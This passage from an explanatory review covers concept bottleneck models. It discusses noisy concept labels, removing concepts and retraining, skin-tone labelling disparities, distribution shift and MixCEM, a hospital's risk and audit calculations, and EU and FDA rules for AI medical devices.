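| Does the name match what the model learned? | Compare names with the training data, then change the feature and watch the score | "Orange bill" for a black bill |
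| Can the expert see it? | Count how often annotators could not | A colour under the tail |
| Is it relevant for a legitimate reason? | Ask an expert, then test cases where the usual association is reversed | A ruler beside a skin lesion, or "Attractive" in a list meant to predict attractiveness |
| Do people label it the same way for every group? | Have other experts relabel a sample from each group | Redness that annotators miss on dark skin |
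| Is anything missing? | Look for cases with the same true concept values but different labels | Growth of a mole over time |

Some evidence on visibility already exists for the birds. According to Saralajew and colleagues, the crowdworkers gave each answer a certainty score from 1 to 4, with 1 meaning they could not see the feature. A developer could count the 1s for each concept and give a lower rank to features that people often can't see. Black under the tail, ninth in the corrected ranking, would be an obvious candidate.

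Consistency is harder to check because only one crowdworker labelled each photograph. The dataset can show that two photographs of a species have different labels, but to find out whether two people would label the same photograph differently, someone would have to label a sample again.

The bird list does well on relevance. *CUB 200 2011*, the dataset's own documentation, reports that its attributes came from an online tool for identifying bird species, so people already use them for this task. But the attributes are all visual. Birdwatchers separate some similar flycatchers mainly by voice, which photographs don't record, so improving the labels can't add that information.

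Whether a concept is relevant also depends on where people will use the model. A lake in the background is reasonable evidence of a waterbird for someone out birdwatching, but useless for identifying birds in a rescue centre. An auditor therefore has to know the intended use before calling a concept improper.

### How much damage do wrong labels do?

Even a well-chosen list can have bad labels. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the damage by randomly flipping 10% to 40% of the concept labels for the bird photographs and a set of animal images before training. The table shows the results for birds, with the concept predictor and the label predictor trained separately.

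| Share of concept labels flipped | Right concepts | Right species | Right species after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

With 40% of the labels flipped, the model identifies almost no birds, yet it still gets 85% of the concepts right by the usual measure. Correcting all 112 concepts raises its bird identification accuracy to only 53.1%, well below what the clean model achieves without help. The expert's values are perfect in this test, but the label predictor learned its weights from the flipped labels.

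Flipping 10% of the labels at random makes far more than 10% of the "present" labels wrong, because most features are absent from most birds. If 15% of birds have a feature, then after the flips 13.5% of the birds have a true "present" label and 8.5% have a false one, so nearly four in ten "present" labels are wrong. With 20% flipped, almost six in ten are wrong.

Flipping the species labels instead did little harm. Park and colleagues say this is partly because the label predictor is a simple weighted sum, which is less able to fit wrong labels. Replacing it with a small neural network gave slightly worse results, and the gap widened at 20% noise.

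The loss of concept accuracy was also very uneven. About 23% of the concepts lost more accuracy than average, and Park and colleagues call these susceptible. With 20% of labels flipped, the model predicted the susceptible concepts with 66.5% accuracy and the others with 99.0%. At 40%, the figures were 39.6% and 98.6%. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the decision were all susceptible.

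Park and colleagues suspect that the susceptible concepts are more ambiguous, but a simpler explanation may be that a model trained on noisy labels increasingly answers "absent". It would then stay accurate on the many features a bird lacks and fail on the few it has, which are also the ones that identify it. This would fit the 23% figure, because Park and colleagues appear to have measured susceptibility separately for each species, and a typical bird has close to 23% of the listed features. If this explanation is right, overall concept accuracy will hide the problem.

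The proposed remedy has two parts. One is sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that solves

min over w of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) ]

where w stands for the network's weights, L is the training loss, and ε is a small change to the weights of size at most ρ. At each step, the method finds the nearby weights with roughly the highest loss and then adjusts the network to reduce the loss there. The result is a network whose loss changes little when its weights change a little, which tends to make it less sensitive to individual wrong labels. The other part is to correct the most uncertain concepts first when the model is in use.

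Most of the improvement came from correcting the most uncertain concepts first. With 20% of labels flipped, ten random corrections raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while ten corrections in order of uncertainty raised it to 82.0%. Adding the new training method brought accuracy to 85.1%. With 40% of labels flipped, the ordering and the training method together reached only 12.4%, so the labels themselves need repair.

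A model trained on noisy labels depends more on expert correction, and the expert's mistakes also do it more harm. When a simulated expert entered a few wrong values, the model trained on clean labels lost little accuracy, while those trained on noisy labels lost considerably more.

Random flips only partly represent real errors, which can also be systematic. Majority voting removes many random mistakes but keeps those that most annotators share. Systematic errors can also leave the model's accuracy almost intact. Park and colleagues had ChatGPT fill in the concept values for each species and reported that its answers matched the human labels only 21.8% of the time. This figure may count only features marked as present. It can't be ordinary agreement on yes-or-no answers, because reversing every answer would then give 78.2%. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels still identified 68.5% of the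 birds, just 5.8 percentage points fewer than with the human labels. Like the class-level labels, ChatGPT's answers can work as a code for the species even when they are wrong.

Joint training can hide the problem too. With 40% of concept labels flipped, the jointly trained bird model's concept accuracy fell to 57.3%, but it still identified half of the species, evidently because of leakage. A developer who checked only species accuracy would choose this model, and an expert would then have to correct concepts that it had largely stopped predicting.

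The concept names in this paper also need checking. Park and colleagues say they use the 112 concepts from 2020, but their examples include "blue upperparts", "yellow upper tail" and "orange upper tail", none of which is on that list. A shift by one place would not explain all three. The names don't affect the accuracy figures, but they do affect the examples of which features matter for a species.

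### Removing a concept and retraining

Sometimes a concept's labels are fine but the concept shouldn't be in the model. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, let people remove such concepts and then retrain the model. They worked with models that find their own concepts or choose them from a large bank of phrases. These models need no concept labels, but they readily pick up features of the background.

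The main example is Waterbirds, a set of images that place birds on land or water backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of landbirds are on land and 95% of waterbirds are on water, so the model can use the background as a shortcut.

Deleting the background concepts seems an obvious fix, but an invented example shows why it can fail. Suppose a model computes

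logit = −1.5 + 2 × (lake) + 1 × (webbed feet)

and predicts a waterbird when the logit is above 0. The feet are rarely visible, so the "webbed feet" score has become another measure of the background. It is 0.8 in every picture with water and 0.2 in every picture without, whatever the bird.

| | Bird on water | Bird on land |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.3 (waterbird) | −1.3 (landbird) |
| Lake removed | −0.7 (landbird) | −1.3 (landbird) |
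| Lake removed, constant retrained to −0.5 | 0.3 (waterbird) | −0.3 (landbird) |

Removing the lake concept makes the model call every bird a landbird. Ordinary retraining on the same pictures adjusts the constant and restores the original decisions, which still depend entirely on the background. The list now looks clean because "webbed feet" is what an expert would want the model to use.

The real models behaved similarly. One had relied on concepts such as "harbor" and "lake" for waterbirds and "forest" and "tree" for landbirds. After people removed the background concepts and the developers retrained the model normally, "water" and "bamboo" appeared among its top concepts. Enouen and Galhotra therefore designed a retraining method, CBDebug, that uses the removed concepts to find the pictures where the shortcut doesn't work:

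1. The original model scores every training picture for each removed concept, so nobody has to label the backgrounds by hand.
2. The developer makes a second copy of the data in which these scores stay in place but the bird labels are shuffled. This breaks the link between bird and background.
3. A small classifier learns to tell shuffled pairs of label and scores from real ones. If it gives a picture a probability η of coming from the shuffled copy, the picture gets a weight of η / (1 − η). Unusual combinations, such as a waterbird on land, get high weights.
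4. Pictures with low weights are more likely to have an unwanted feature mixed in. A waterbird on water may get some bamboo, while its label stays the same.
5. The model trains again on the altered and weighted pictures.

The table below gives the average weights for one user's choice of concepts. The last column gives the weights that would completely remove the link between bird and background, calculated from the number of pictures in each group.

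| | Pictures | Average weight | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 | 14.7 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The weighting makes the shortcut less useful but doesn't eliminate it. Counted by weight, about 88% of landbirds and 39% of waterbirds are now on land, compared with 95% and 5% before. The shortcut probably remains partly because the model's background scores are an imperfect measure of the actual background. The mixed-in features are meant to weaken the link further.

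Enouen and Galhotra tested the method on two kinds of model. PIP-Net uses small image patches as concepts, while a post-hoc CBM scores phrases such as "hooked beak" with a vision-language model. The researchers also used photographs of cats and dogs in which the shortcut was whether the animal was indoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of animal and setting where it does worst.

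| | PIP-Net, birds | PIP-Net, cats and dogs | Post-hoc CBM, birds | Post-hoc CBM, cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Removal only | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Removal and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Removal and CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removal alone helped PIP-Net a little and made the post-hoc CBM much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that the number of concepts explains the difference. PIP-Net had around 100 to 200, while the post-hoc CBM used only 10 to 30, so removal left it with few others to use. CBDebug did better than ordinary retraining in all four cases, but the 51.9% varied by about 16 points between runs and is still poor for a choice between two answers. Weighting the pictures without altering them did slightly better on that task, at 55.6%.

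Six computer science graduate students, not ornithologists, chose which concepts to remove. When two of them reviewed the same PIP-Net model, they agreed on 98% of the bird concepts and 82% of the cat and dog concepts. For the post-hoc CBM, they agreed on only 51% of the bird concepts and 45% of the cat and dog concepts. The method still worked fairly well, but an auditor shouldn't treat one person's list of improper concepts as settled.

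Enouen and Galhotra also let GPT-3.5-turbo choose the concepts to remove. In a test on hair colour in celebrity photographs, the original model had associated "female face" with blond hair and "male face" with dark hair. CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%. The average presumably fell because sex helps predict hair colour in that dataset. Someone has to decide whether that loss is acceptable, since the concept list doesn't determine it.

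The medical result was much weaker. For skin lesions, the improper cues included rulers, hair and ink markings. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant lesion above a random benign one. The original model scored 39.3% on test images chosen to expose the shortcuts, below the 50% expected from guessing. CBDebug raised the score to 58.0%, with a variation of nearly 12 points between runs, which is still too unreliable for diagnosing cancer.

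### When labels are less accurate for some patients

A ruler is easy to recognise as an improper concept, but in dermatology even a proper concept can fail for one group of patients. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) tested diagnostic systems on photographs of biopsy-confirmed skin conditions. The systems did worse on dark skin than on light skin, as did dermatologists, who often supply the labels for such systems. Training the systems further on the new photographs closed their performance gap between skin tones.

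These were not concept models, and the gap may be larger or smaller in current systems. The finding about dermatologists matters just as much for concept models, because experts both label the concepts and correct them.

For example, inflammation can look violet or brown on dark skin, and an annotator who expects red may miss it. Suppose 40 of 100 dark-skinned patients have inflamed skin, but the annotators record redness in only 20 of them. A model that copies the annotators exactly will have 100% concept accuracy in this group and miss half of the inflammation. Comparing accuracy across skin tones won't reveal the problem, because the test labels contain the same mistakes. If a better model detected all 40 cases, a simulated expert that relies on those labels would wrongly change 20 of them to absent.

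Overall accuracy can hide the failure even when the labels are right. A concept predictor that is right for 94% of 900 light-skinned patients and 70% of 100 dark-skinned patients has an overall accuracy of 91.6%. An auditor therefore needs separate results for each group and for each concept within it, measured against labels from clinicians experienced with that skin tone. Where possible, those clinicians should examine the patients in person.

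Removing a concept for skin tone would not help the missed patients, since the "redness" labels would still be wrong. CBDebug wouldn't help either, because it changes how much each picture counts but keeps the existing labels. The repair is to relabel redness on dark skin and then retrain both parts of the model, including the label predictor, because it may have given redness too little weight when half of the cases were missing.

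## Taking a correctable model into use: changed inputs and risk assessment

Better labels and retraining improve a model for the kind of images its developer has. A hospital may give it images from a different scanner or mix of patients. Researchers call this difference between training inputs and inputs in use a distribution shift. It can lower the accuracy of the concepts, and in some models it also stops corrections from working properly.

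### Birds on unfamiliar backgrounds

In 2020, Koh and colleagues tested an extreme shift in image backgrounds. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto pictures of places, giving each species its own type of place. In training, one species of cuckoo might always appear on forest paths. For the test, the researchers shuffled the pairings of species and place, so the same species might appear in coffee shops. The table compares the results with those on ordinary photographs.

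| | Wrong species, ordinary photographs | Wrong species, changed backgrounds | Wrong concepts, ordinary photographs | Wrong concepts, changed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 17.5% | 62.7% | – | – |
| Joint CBM | 19.9% | 48.2% | 3.1% | 6.9% |
| Sequential CBM | 24.3% | 49.6% | 3.4% | 7.2% |
| Independent CBM | 24.0% | 48.2% | 3.4% | 7.2% |

The standard network was the most accurate model on ordinary photographs and the least accurate on the changed ones. But the CBMs also misidentified about half the birds, and they made roughly eight concept errors per photograph instead of four.

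Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to many species sharing each concept. Black wings appear on many types of background in training, so no single background predicts them well. This makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it, because each species had its own type of background and its own row of concept values. A network could still have predicted every concept from the background.

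Koh and colleagues call this a toy experiment and don't expect every list of concepts to make a model more robust. In a hospital, a concept can correlate with the setting as closely as the diagnosis does. If nearly all the training X-rays with hardened bone came from one clinic's machine, the concept predictor could learn to recognise the machine, and the bottleneck would offer little protection against a change of machine.

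### Why a correction can fail on an unfamiliar image

An expert who can still read the image could in principle make up for the shift by correcting the concepts. In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga and four colleagues tested this with simulated experts and found that whether it works depends on what a correction changes inside the model.

In a plain CBM whose concepts are probabilities, marking a concept "present" sets its value to 1, whatever the image looks like. Once an expert has corrected every concept, no values computed from the image remain. Accuracy on noisy photographs therefore rose to the same level as on clean ones when the simulated expert supplied all the values.

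In a concept embedding model (CEM), a correction only selects the "present" or the "absent" vector, and the model computes both from the image. If the image is unlike those in training, the selected vector may also be unlike those in training, and the label predictor can then predict the wrong label. The CEMs stayed much less accurate on noisy photographs than on clean ones even after the expert had corrected every concept. The researchers call this leakage poisoning, because the extra information that makes the model more accurate on familiar images makes it less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

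Their alternative, MixCEM, gives each concept a fixed "present" vector and a fixed "absent" vector, which are the same for every image. To each it adds a residual, a second vector computed from the image, and shrinks the residual when the model is unsure about the concept:

vector = fixed vector + (1 − H) × residual

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here p is the predicted probability that the concept is present, and H is the entropy of that prediction in bits. At p = 0.5, H is 1 and the residual disappears, while at p = 0.99 about 92% of it remains. The method assumes that the model will usually be less sure of its concepts on an unfamiliar image, as the CEMs were on noisy photographs.

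Suppose that each vector is a single number and that "veil present" is normally about 2 in training. Noise in the photograph produces a residual of −3. The dermatologist sees the veil and marks it as present.

| Model | Predicted probability of a veil | Number passed on after the correction | Usual number for "present" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CBM | any | 1 | 1 |
| CEM | any | −1 | about 2 |
| MixCEM, unsure | 0.40 | 1.91 | about 2 |
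| MixCEM, confidently wrong | 0.02 | −0.58 | about 2 |

The correction works almost perfectly if the noise has made MixCEM unsure, but fails if the model is confidently wrong. MixCEM's calibration after training reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. MixCEM also averages its answer over 50 runs, randomly dropping some residuals in each, so the real effect would be milder than in the example. Still, a new scanner could produce images on which the model is confidently wrong.

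Training adds a penalty for wrong labels predicted from only the true concepts and the fixed vectors. The penalty trains the label predictor to work without residuals, and it also improved the model's response to corrections on ordinary images.

### What MixCEM gained

On clean photographs with a quarter of the usual bird concepts, MixCEM identified 74.5% of the birds, about the same as a CEM (74.4%) and far more than a plain CBM (56.5%). The researchers then changed random pixels to imitate a faulty image. With 5% of the pixels corrupted, MixCEM's accuracy before any correction fell by about 45 points to 29.7%, and the CEM's fell to 24.1%.

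The advantage grew when concepts were corrected. On noisy animal images with only a tenth of the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report improvements of up to about 48% over a CEM and 41% over a CEM trained with simulated corrections. They found similar patterns with blurred, shrunken and distorted images.

After the expert had supplied every concept on the short list, MixCEM scored more than ten points higher on the birds with changed backgrounds than the CEM trained with simulated corrections. With the full list and no corrections, a different model that also uses fixed vectors scored highest on these birds. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suspect that fixed vectors help here because they cannot carry information about the background.

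They also propose a minimum standard that a developer could apply to any correctable model. For every set S of concepts that an expert might correct,

accuracy after correcting S ≥ accuracy of the best classifier that sees only S

If a model falls short of the standard, the scores it takes from the image are making its predictions worse, and the hospital would do better to use the expert's answers alone. On noisy images, MixCEM met the standard almost everywhere except on one set of small images whose concept labels came from software. Among the models designed to cope with a short concept list, it was the only one that usually met the standard.

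The simulated expert copied the dataset's labels, so the noise never affected its answers. A badly blurred X-ray could affect a radiologist's answers. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that if the shift makes a concept unreadable to the expert, she can't correct it and the poisoning may remain. When the concept list was short, MixCEM also didn't always recover its full accuracy on noisy images, even with every concept corrected.

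### A risk assessment for one hospital

Tests on shuffled backgrounds and random pixels can't show how a hospital's images differ from the training data, so the hospital needs an assessment of its particular clinic, staff and patients. Suppose a hospital is considering a larger version of the lesion model, with 112 concepts ranked from most to least informative. It expects to run 10,000 images a year through the model, and 3% of the lesions are melanomas.

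The hospital first has to decide who will correct the concepts. A correction helps on average only if that person is more accurate than the model on that concept. The hospital could ask the nurses and trainees who will use the tool to label a few hundred local images without seeing the model's values, and compare their answers with those of a specialist panel. If a trainee covers the evenings, the department's average accuracy is a poor guide to how accurate the evening corrections will be.

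The test should also run at the clinic's normal pace. Participants in Bogani and colleagues' study left most wrong concepts unchanged even with a short list and no patients waiting. Checking eight concepts at three seconds each takes 24 seconds. If staff have only ten seconds, they will probably check three concepts and skip the rest, whatever the protocol requires.

What a missed case costs determines which corrections matter. Suppose the clinic considers one missed melanoma as bad as nine unnecessary biopsies. It should then do a biopsy whenever the probability of melanoma exceeds

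1 / (1 + 9) = 10%

The small lesion model gave one melanoma a probability of 0.34, which rose to 0.83 when the dermatologist entered a veil that the model had missed. Under this rule, the clinic would have done a biopsy either way. If the model scores all three concepts at 0, a lesion gets a probability of 0.05 and no biopsy. If that lesion has a veil that the model missed, the correction raises the probability to 0.38 and the patient gets a biopsy. This clinic should therefore spend more of its checking time on lesions the model rates as harmless, including those it rates with high confidence.

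The patients may differ from those in the training data even if every concept is correct. Suppose 30% of the training lesions were melanomas, compared with 3% at this hospital. If melanomas and harmless lesions otherwise look the same in both places, the right adjustment is

local odds = model's odds × (3/97) / (30/70)

A probability of 0.83 then becomes about 0.26. The concept values are all correct, so the dermatologist has nothing to change, and the developer has to adjust the label predictor for the local patients. Before any clinician relies on the model, the hospital can look for such problems by running it on several months of past images with known diagnoses. The hospital should compare results by scanner, age group and skin tone, and check whether the concept scores are similar to those on the developer's test images.

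Once the tool is in use, the log should keep both the model's original value and the expert's value for each concept. It should also record who made the change, how long they spent, which scanner and model version they used, and the patient's final diagnosis. If the system stores only the final values, nobody can later tell whether the experts' changes improved on the model's values.

The hospital can use the log to spot a possible change in its images. It handles about 192 images a week, so if staff normally change the veil value on 4% of them, they make about eight changes a week. Sixteen or more in one week would happen by chance less than once in a hundred weeks, so someone should find out whether a camera or a lamp has changed. A fall in the number of changes is harder to interpret, because the model may have improved or the staff may have stopped checking. Training sessions with deliberately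 wrong concept values could help tell the two apart.

### How many hours checking takes

At three seconds per concept, the checking time for 10,000 images is:

| Concepts checked per image | Hours per year |
|---|---|
| 8 | 67 |
| 16 | 133 |
| 32 | 267 |
| 112 | 933 |

Checking the whole list would take one person about 23 weeks at 40 hours a week, while checking eight concepts would take less than two weeks. These estimates assume three seconds per check, which is probably optimistic for a finding that requires zooming in. At ten seconds, even the eight concepts would take 222 hours.

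To cover some of what the short list leaves out, the hospital can draw 300 cases at random and have a specialist check all 112 concepts and the diagnosis. Checking the concepts alone takes 300 × 112 × 3 seconds, or 28 hours. Adding the short list for every image brings the total to about 95 hours, roughly a tenth of the time for checking everything.

Before it starts, the hospital has to decide what counts as a fault. Counting only errors that would have changed what the clinic did for the patient is more useful than counting every wrong concept value. The Matryoshka bird model got about four concept values wrong per photograph, so under the broader definition a similar tool would have a fault in nearly every case.

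Suppose the specialist finds no faults. If a fraction q of all cases had a fault, the chance of drawing 300 cases without one would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099

The hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. When the specialist finds no faults, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. It rises to about 1.6% if the specialist finds one fault and about 2.6% if there are three.

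### What a clean sample can hide

A fault rate of 1% would still mean 100 patients a year, and rarer faults can easily escape the sample altogether.

| Fault | Patients affected per year | Chance that 300 random cases include none |
|---|---|---|
| Affects one image in 1,000 | 10 | 74% |
| Affects one in five patients from a group that makes up 1% of the total | 20 | 55% |
| The model misses one melanoma in five | 60 | 16% |
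| Affects one image in 100 | 100 | 5% |

The melanoma figure shows why a low overall fault rate can be misleading. With 3% of lesions malignant, a sample of 300 contains about nine melanomas. Even if the model gets all nine right, its true miss rate could be as high as 28% at the same level of confidence. Checking 300 confirmed melanomas and finding no misses would lower that limit to 1%, but the hospital sees only about 300 a year. The hospital also needs a separate sample to check the model on a small group of patients.

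The limit also assumes that the specialist recognises every fault. If she spots only 70% of them, a clean sample of 300 supports a limit of about 1.4%. If she makes the same mistake as the people who labelled the training data, such as missing redness on dark skin, checking more cases won't reveal it. She should record her own answers before seeing the model's, which may otherwise influence the audit as well.

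Some faults don't show up in the concept values. A specialist can confirm all 112 values and still miss that a mole has doubled in size, because the list has no concept for growth. Melanomas that both the model and the specialist judged harmless will appear only in later biopsies or cancer records. A sample drawn in spring can't show how the model performs with a scanner that the hospital installs in October. It therefore makes sense to repeat the audit after any change of equipment, software or patient group, and to link the log to later diagnoses.

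### The European rules and their new dates

The European Union's AI Act will require the companies that sell such tools to do much of this work, but those requirements don't apply yet. The Act sets duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, most AI medical devices are high-risk, apart from a narrow category that manufacturers can certify themselves.

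In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses listed in the Act, such as AI in recruitment or education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists medical devices among these products, so a hospital imaging tool would normally fall under the later date. Until then, the EU's existing medical device rules apply, including their requirements for safety, clinical evidence and monitoring.

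A tool that a hospital buys after August 2028 may not have to meet the new duties. A manufacturer that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model as long as the design doesn't change. A significant change to the design brings the tool under the full duties. This could discourage a developer from repairing an older tool, because relabelling a concept and retraining the network would make the tool safer but might also count as a significant change.

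The details may change further. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where device law already protects patients equally well, so that some of the Act's duties can be limited. A separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would move medical devices into a part of the Act where, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells, very few of its provisions would still apply. The firm adds that this wouldn't be deregulation, since device law would remain.

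The German Medical Association (2026) objects that the move would create legal uncertainty and reduce patient safety. It wants the EU either to drop the change or to write the high-risk requirements into device law, together with Article 26 of the AI Act. Article 26 requires organisations that use a system, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor how the system works and to keep its logs. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying the device rules.

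### The US guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices. In January 2025, it published draft recommendations for the whole life of an AI device, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). The draft is still not final. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on a second-priority list, but Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is now a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. FDA guidance isn't binding, but it describes what the agency expects to see when manufacturers apply to sell a device.

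The draft covers many of the same risks as the hospital's assessment. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a risk management file that deals with bias, malfunctions and inaccurate data. Orrick's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) says manufacturers should also collect evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. The FDA warns that performance can get worse in real use. HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the agency as saying that manufacturers should generally have a plan to detect and respond to such changes after a device is on the market.

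Faegre Drinker's *FDA Makes Draft Guidance Available on Lifecycle Management and Marketing Submission Recommendations* notes that the draft explains when the combined performance of the human and the device should affect a study's design. This may be the draft's most relevant advice for a correctable model. A test with a simulated expert can't provide evidence of this combined performance because it measures only how the device responds to perfect answers.

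The table sets the FDA draft beside the four articles of the AI Act that bear most directly on the hospital's assessment.

| | EU AI Act | FDA draft |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Article 9: identify, assess and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Risk management file, including risks from bias and inaccurate data |
| Data | Article 10: relevant and sufficiently representative data, with checks for bias and gaps | Data management and evidence for demographic groups |
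| People | Article 14: users can interpret, disregard and override outputs, and stay aware of automation bias | Human factors and, where relevant, tests of people and device together |
| Accuracy | Article 15: appropriate and consistent accuracy and robustness, with accuracy levels stated in the instructions | Performance validation, and a monitoring plan for later changes |

A screen with editable concepts would help a manufacturer meet Article 14, since users can see and change intermediate findings. But being able to override a value doesn't mean that users will notice when it is wrong. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment on withholding predictions, clinicians chose the right treatment less often when they saw wrong predictions. A hospital that wants evidence of effective oversight should measure how many of the model's errors its own staff catch, how many correct values they change,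 and what happens to the final diagnosis.

Article 10 requires developers to consider the place and setting in which people will use the system. This is relevant to how local patients differ, and it also applies to concept labels because they are part of the training data. Checking labels for different groups may require sensitive information such as ethnic origin. The European Union's 2026 amendment allows developers and users of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. For example, they may do so only if other data wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the information once they have corrected the bias. The amendment doesn't require hospitals and other users to carry out this processing.

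Neither the AI Act's articles nor the FDA draft sets a sample size for an audit like the one above. A hospital that checks 300 cases still has to judge whether a limit of 1% is low enough for the disease and whether rarer groups of patients need separate samples.

The two systems also treat repairs differently. In the US, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives final guidance on these plans. A plan for the lesion model might allow the manufacturer to relabel redness on dark skin and retrain, provided that accuracy doesn't fall for any group of patients. The manufacturer could then fix problems found in an audit sooner.

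The FDA is also considering how much weight to give human checking. In August 2026, it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper assesses risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do if someone relied on it. The paper doesn't cover a lesion classifier, which isn't generative, but the same two measures would be useful for it. If a dermatologist is supposed to check every concept, the tool nominally has little independence. But if the log shows that she almost never opens the list of concepts, the hospital should assess the tool as one that works alone.
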